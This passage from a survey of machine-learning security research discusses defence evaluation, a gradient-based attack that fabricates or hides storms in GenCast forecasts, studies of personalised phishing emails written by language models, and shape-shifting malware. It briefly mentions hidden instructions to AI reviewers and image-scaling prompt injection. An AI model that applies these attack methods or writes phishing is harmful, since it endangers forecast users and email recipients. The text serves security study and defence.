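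Past tests also support this approach, because weak attacks have often made poor defences look good. Suppose the toy malware detector rounds its score to the nearest multiple of 5. The gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it gets stuck. Yet two extra menus lower the score from 5 to −3, which rounds to −5, and the app passes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes real defences that hide the gradient in similar ways. It reports that attacks adapted to this problem circumvented seven of the nine defences examined from one leading conference.

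Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that proved weaker than their developers had reported. They saw these failures as a reason to distrust a field that relies on one measure. The failures are also a reason to test more strictly, since only adaptive attacks revealed the errors. Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a white-box attack succeeds less often than a black-box one, the researchers have probably run it badly.

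Real attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. A gradient mainly saves such an attacker time, and how much depends on whether the system answers queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors are not built to answer queries from outsiders, and treats simple changes made without feedback as the more practical threat.

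Systems that answer an attacker's queries can still be harder to attack than papers suggest. Some studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the experiments. However, image-scaling attacks fooled four commercial services without requiring any knowledge of their models.

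The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a well-designed white-box attack fails, that is good evidence for the defence. A successful attack reveals a flaw but does not show how likely anyone is to exploit it. A company deciding where to spend its money needs to know how likely exploitation is, and most robustness papers do not provide this information.

### Known attacks on systems in use

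*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) looked for a common pattern in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker typically begins by finding a way to send the model unlimited queries and see its responses, which suggests that limiting queries is a sensible precaution. However, some of the catalogue's cases are tests by security researchers, such as Kaspersky's attack on its own malware detector. Another case was closer to brute force than to a calculated attack.

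Language models have since made some attacks much simpler. The scientists who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers were real attackers, and they only had to write a sentence. Trail of Bits needed more preparation to hide text through image scaling in 2025, but that was a research demonstration.

### A false hurricane from satellite data

A recent attack from Berlin shows how hard it can be to judge whether an attacker is realistic. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google weather model that was then the leading AI system of its kind. GenCast divides the globe into a grid, which had 65,160 points in the experiments. The state of the weather contains temperature, wind and other values for every point, more than five million values in total.

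GenCast takes the two latest states and predicts the next one, 12 hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction to calculate the following state. Like an image generator, it starts each prediction with random noise Z and removes the noise in 40 steps:

Zᵢ₊₁ = d(Xᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ, Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁).

Here d is the neural network, and σ is the amount of noise before and after the step. To attack a forecast for two days ahead, the attacker adds small changes δ to the two latest states and tries to

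minimise A(f(Xᵗ + δᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹ + δᵗ⁻¹)),

where f is the whole forecast and A measures how far it is from the attacker's goal. To fabricate a storm in London, for example, A is the lowest wind speed forecast in the area, with a minus sign. For each variable, the changes must average zero and their standard deviation must not exceed a limit ε.

Following the gradient back through all 40 steps would take too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues therefore replaced them with two, one with a high noise level and one with a low one. They drew new levels in each of 50 rounds so that the attack did not depend on one random start.

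The limit ε on the added noise represents control over a single satellite. Satellites supply about 90% of the data for the grid, and roughly 100 of them contribute to the European forecasting system. The researchers estimated that an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the measurement error. To be cautious, they limited the noise to 0.25% of the background error, which is the normal difference between a short-term forecast and the finished grid.

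The researchers chose 100 large cities at random and tried to fabricate extreme wind, heat and rain in the forecast for each. An event counted as extreme if it was in the top 1% for its kind. On average, fabricating extreme wind or heat took a noise level of about 0.08%, and extreme rain took less than 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised the forecast by an average of 111 km/h for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for rain over 12 hours.

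The attack could also hide real events. In simulations, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. It also hid a European heat wave of 2006, but lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A meteorologist would probably have questioned that forecast. The attacker could avoid this by setting a target temperature.

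The researchers tested whether a defender could notice the added noise, and gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the normal variance σ_b² exactly. The attack raises this variance to σ_b² + ε². A statistical test for the increase detected 3.1% of the wind attacks, 3.0% of the heat attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. Two earlier attack methods needed much more noise, so the test detected them in more than 95% of cases, with one exception at 46%.

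### Could anyone carry out the weather attack?

White-box access is a reasonable assumption here, because the developers of many leading weather models have published them. Without it, an attacker would have to query the system, and 1,000 queries would take 500 days if it makes one forecast every 12 hours. Many countries also operate weather satellites, and some have conflicting interests. Imgrund and colleagues consider the attack too difficult for ordinary criminals but attractive to states.

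The attacker's control over the data is less convincing. According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the percentage is the strength of the noise, which the attack spreads over the whole grid. The researchers did not alter any satellite's measurements. An optimisation procedure combines such measurements with other data and a short-term forecast before they reach the grid, and an attacker would have to alter them so that this procedure produced exactly the right changes in the grid. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that their noise limit keeps the scenario realistic. They also expect future models to process the raw measurements directly, which would make the necessary changes easier to calculate.

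Timing is another obstacle. The attack calculates its changes from the finished grid, which does not exist when the satellite transmits its data. An attacker would have to predict the grid, and the experiments do not show whether the attack would still work with an approximate one. The attacker would also have to keep up the manipulation as new forecasts replace the old ones.

The experiments therefore show that GenCast reacts strongly to tiny changes in its input, but not that one satellite is enough to cause those changes. A state that controls a satellite is still a plausible attacker, and hiding a hurricane could kill many people. An attacker can knock over a stop sign more easily than compute adversarial stickers for it, but has no equally simple way to hide a storm from forecasters.

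Checking the AI forecast against a conventional physics-based model would help against fabricated storms. If operators ran this check only when the AI predicted extreme weather, they would miss storms that an attack had hidden. The researchers recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasts until operators can fully trust their data sources. Always running both models would be a less drastic precaution, although their forecasts also differ for harmless reasons.

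### Phishing and malicious code from language models

An attacker who uses a language model to write emails or code needs no access to a victim's model. Rieck's project MALFOY covers phishing, among other subjects, according to *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security (MALFOY)*. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues from Berlin, Bochum and the French institute Inria tested how well language models can write emails tailored to individual recipients.

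Researchers sent harmless test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The personalised emails used only public information about the recipients. Anyone who clicked the link reached a page that explained the exercise.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a language model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
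| Generic, from a language model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first group because it divides by the emails sent, while the other rates refer to emails delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails almost triples the click rate, but their comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The personalised emails went to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones apparently went to people without it. In the smaller groups that had public information but received a generic email, between 3% and 8% clicked. Personalisation still seems to help the attacker, but the factor is perhaps closer to two than three.

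A personalised email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. Apruzzese and colleagues had found that most papers lacked this kind of cost estimate. Emails written by people worked better, but 100 of them took almost 12 hours to write. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no such gap in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). Automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% in a control group. With only 101 participants in four groups, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

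The university's mail filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. Czybik and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on limiting the damage after a click, for example by requiring a second login factor and giving each account only the rights it needs. BIFOLD also advises organisations to include personalised emails in their training.

Another recommendation is to reduce the public information that people can link to an email address. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025) only partly supports this, because people with the most public information clicked about half as often as those with less. The researchers share their code only with security institutions and academic partners, under the conditions given in the paper.

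The Machine Learning and Security research group presented its work on shape-shifting malicious code at the AsiaCCS conference in Bangalore in June 2026. Such code is harder to recognise by fixed signatures because its form keeps changing. The earlier attacks on Drebin and on code attribution used transformations that researchers had written for the purpose. A language model can generate such changes without information about the detector, but it often breaks the program, as GPT-4o did in the 2025 attribution study. A malware author could test the results and discard the failures.
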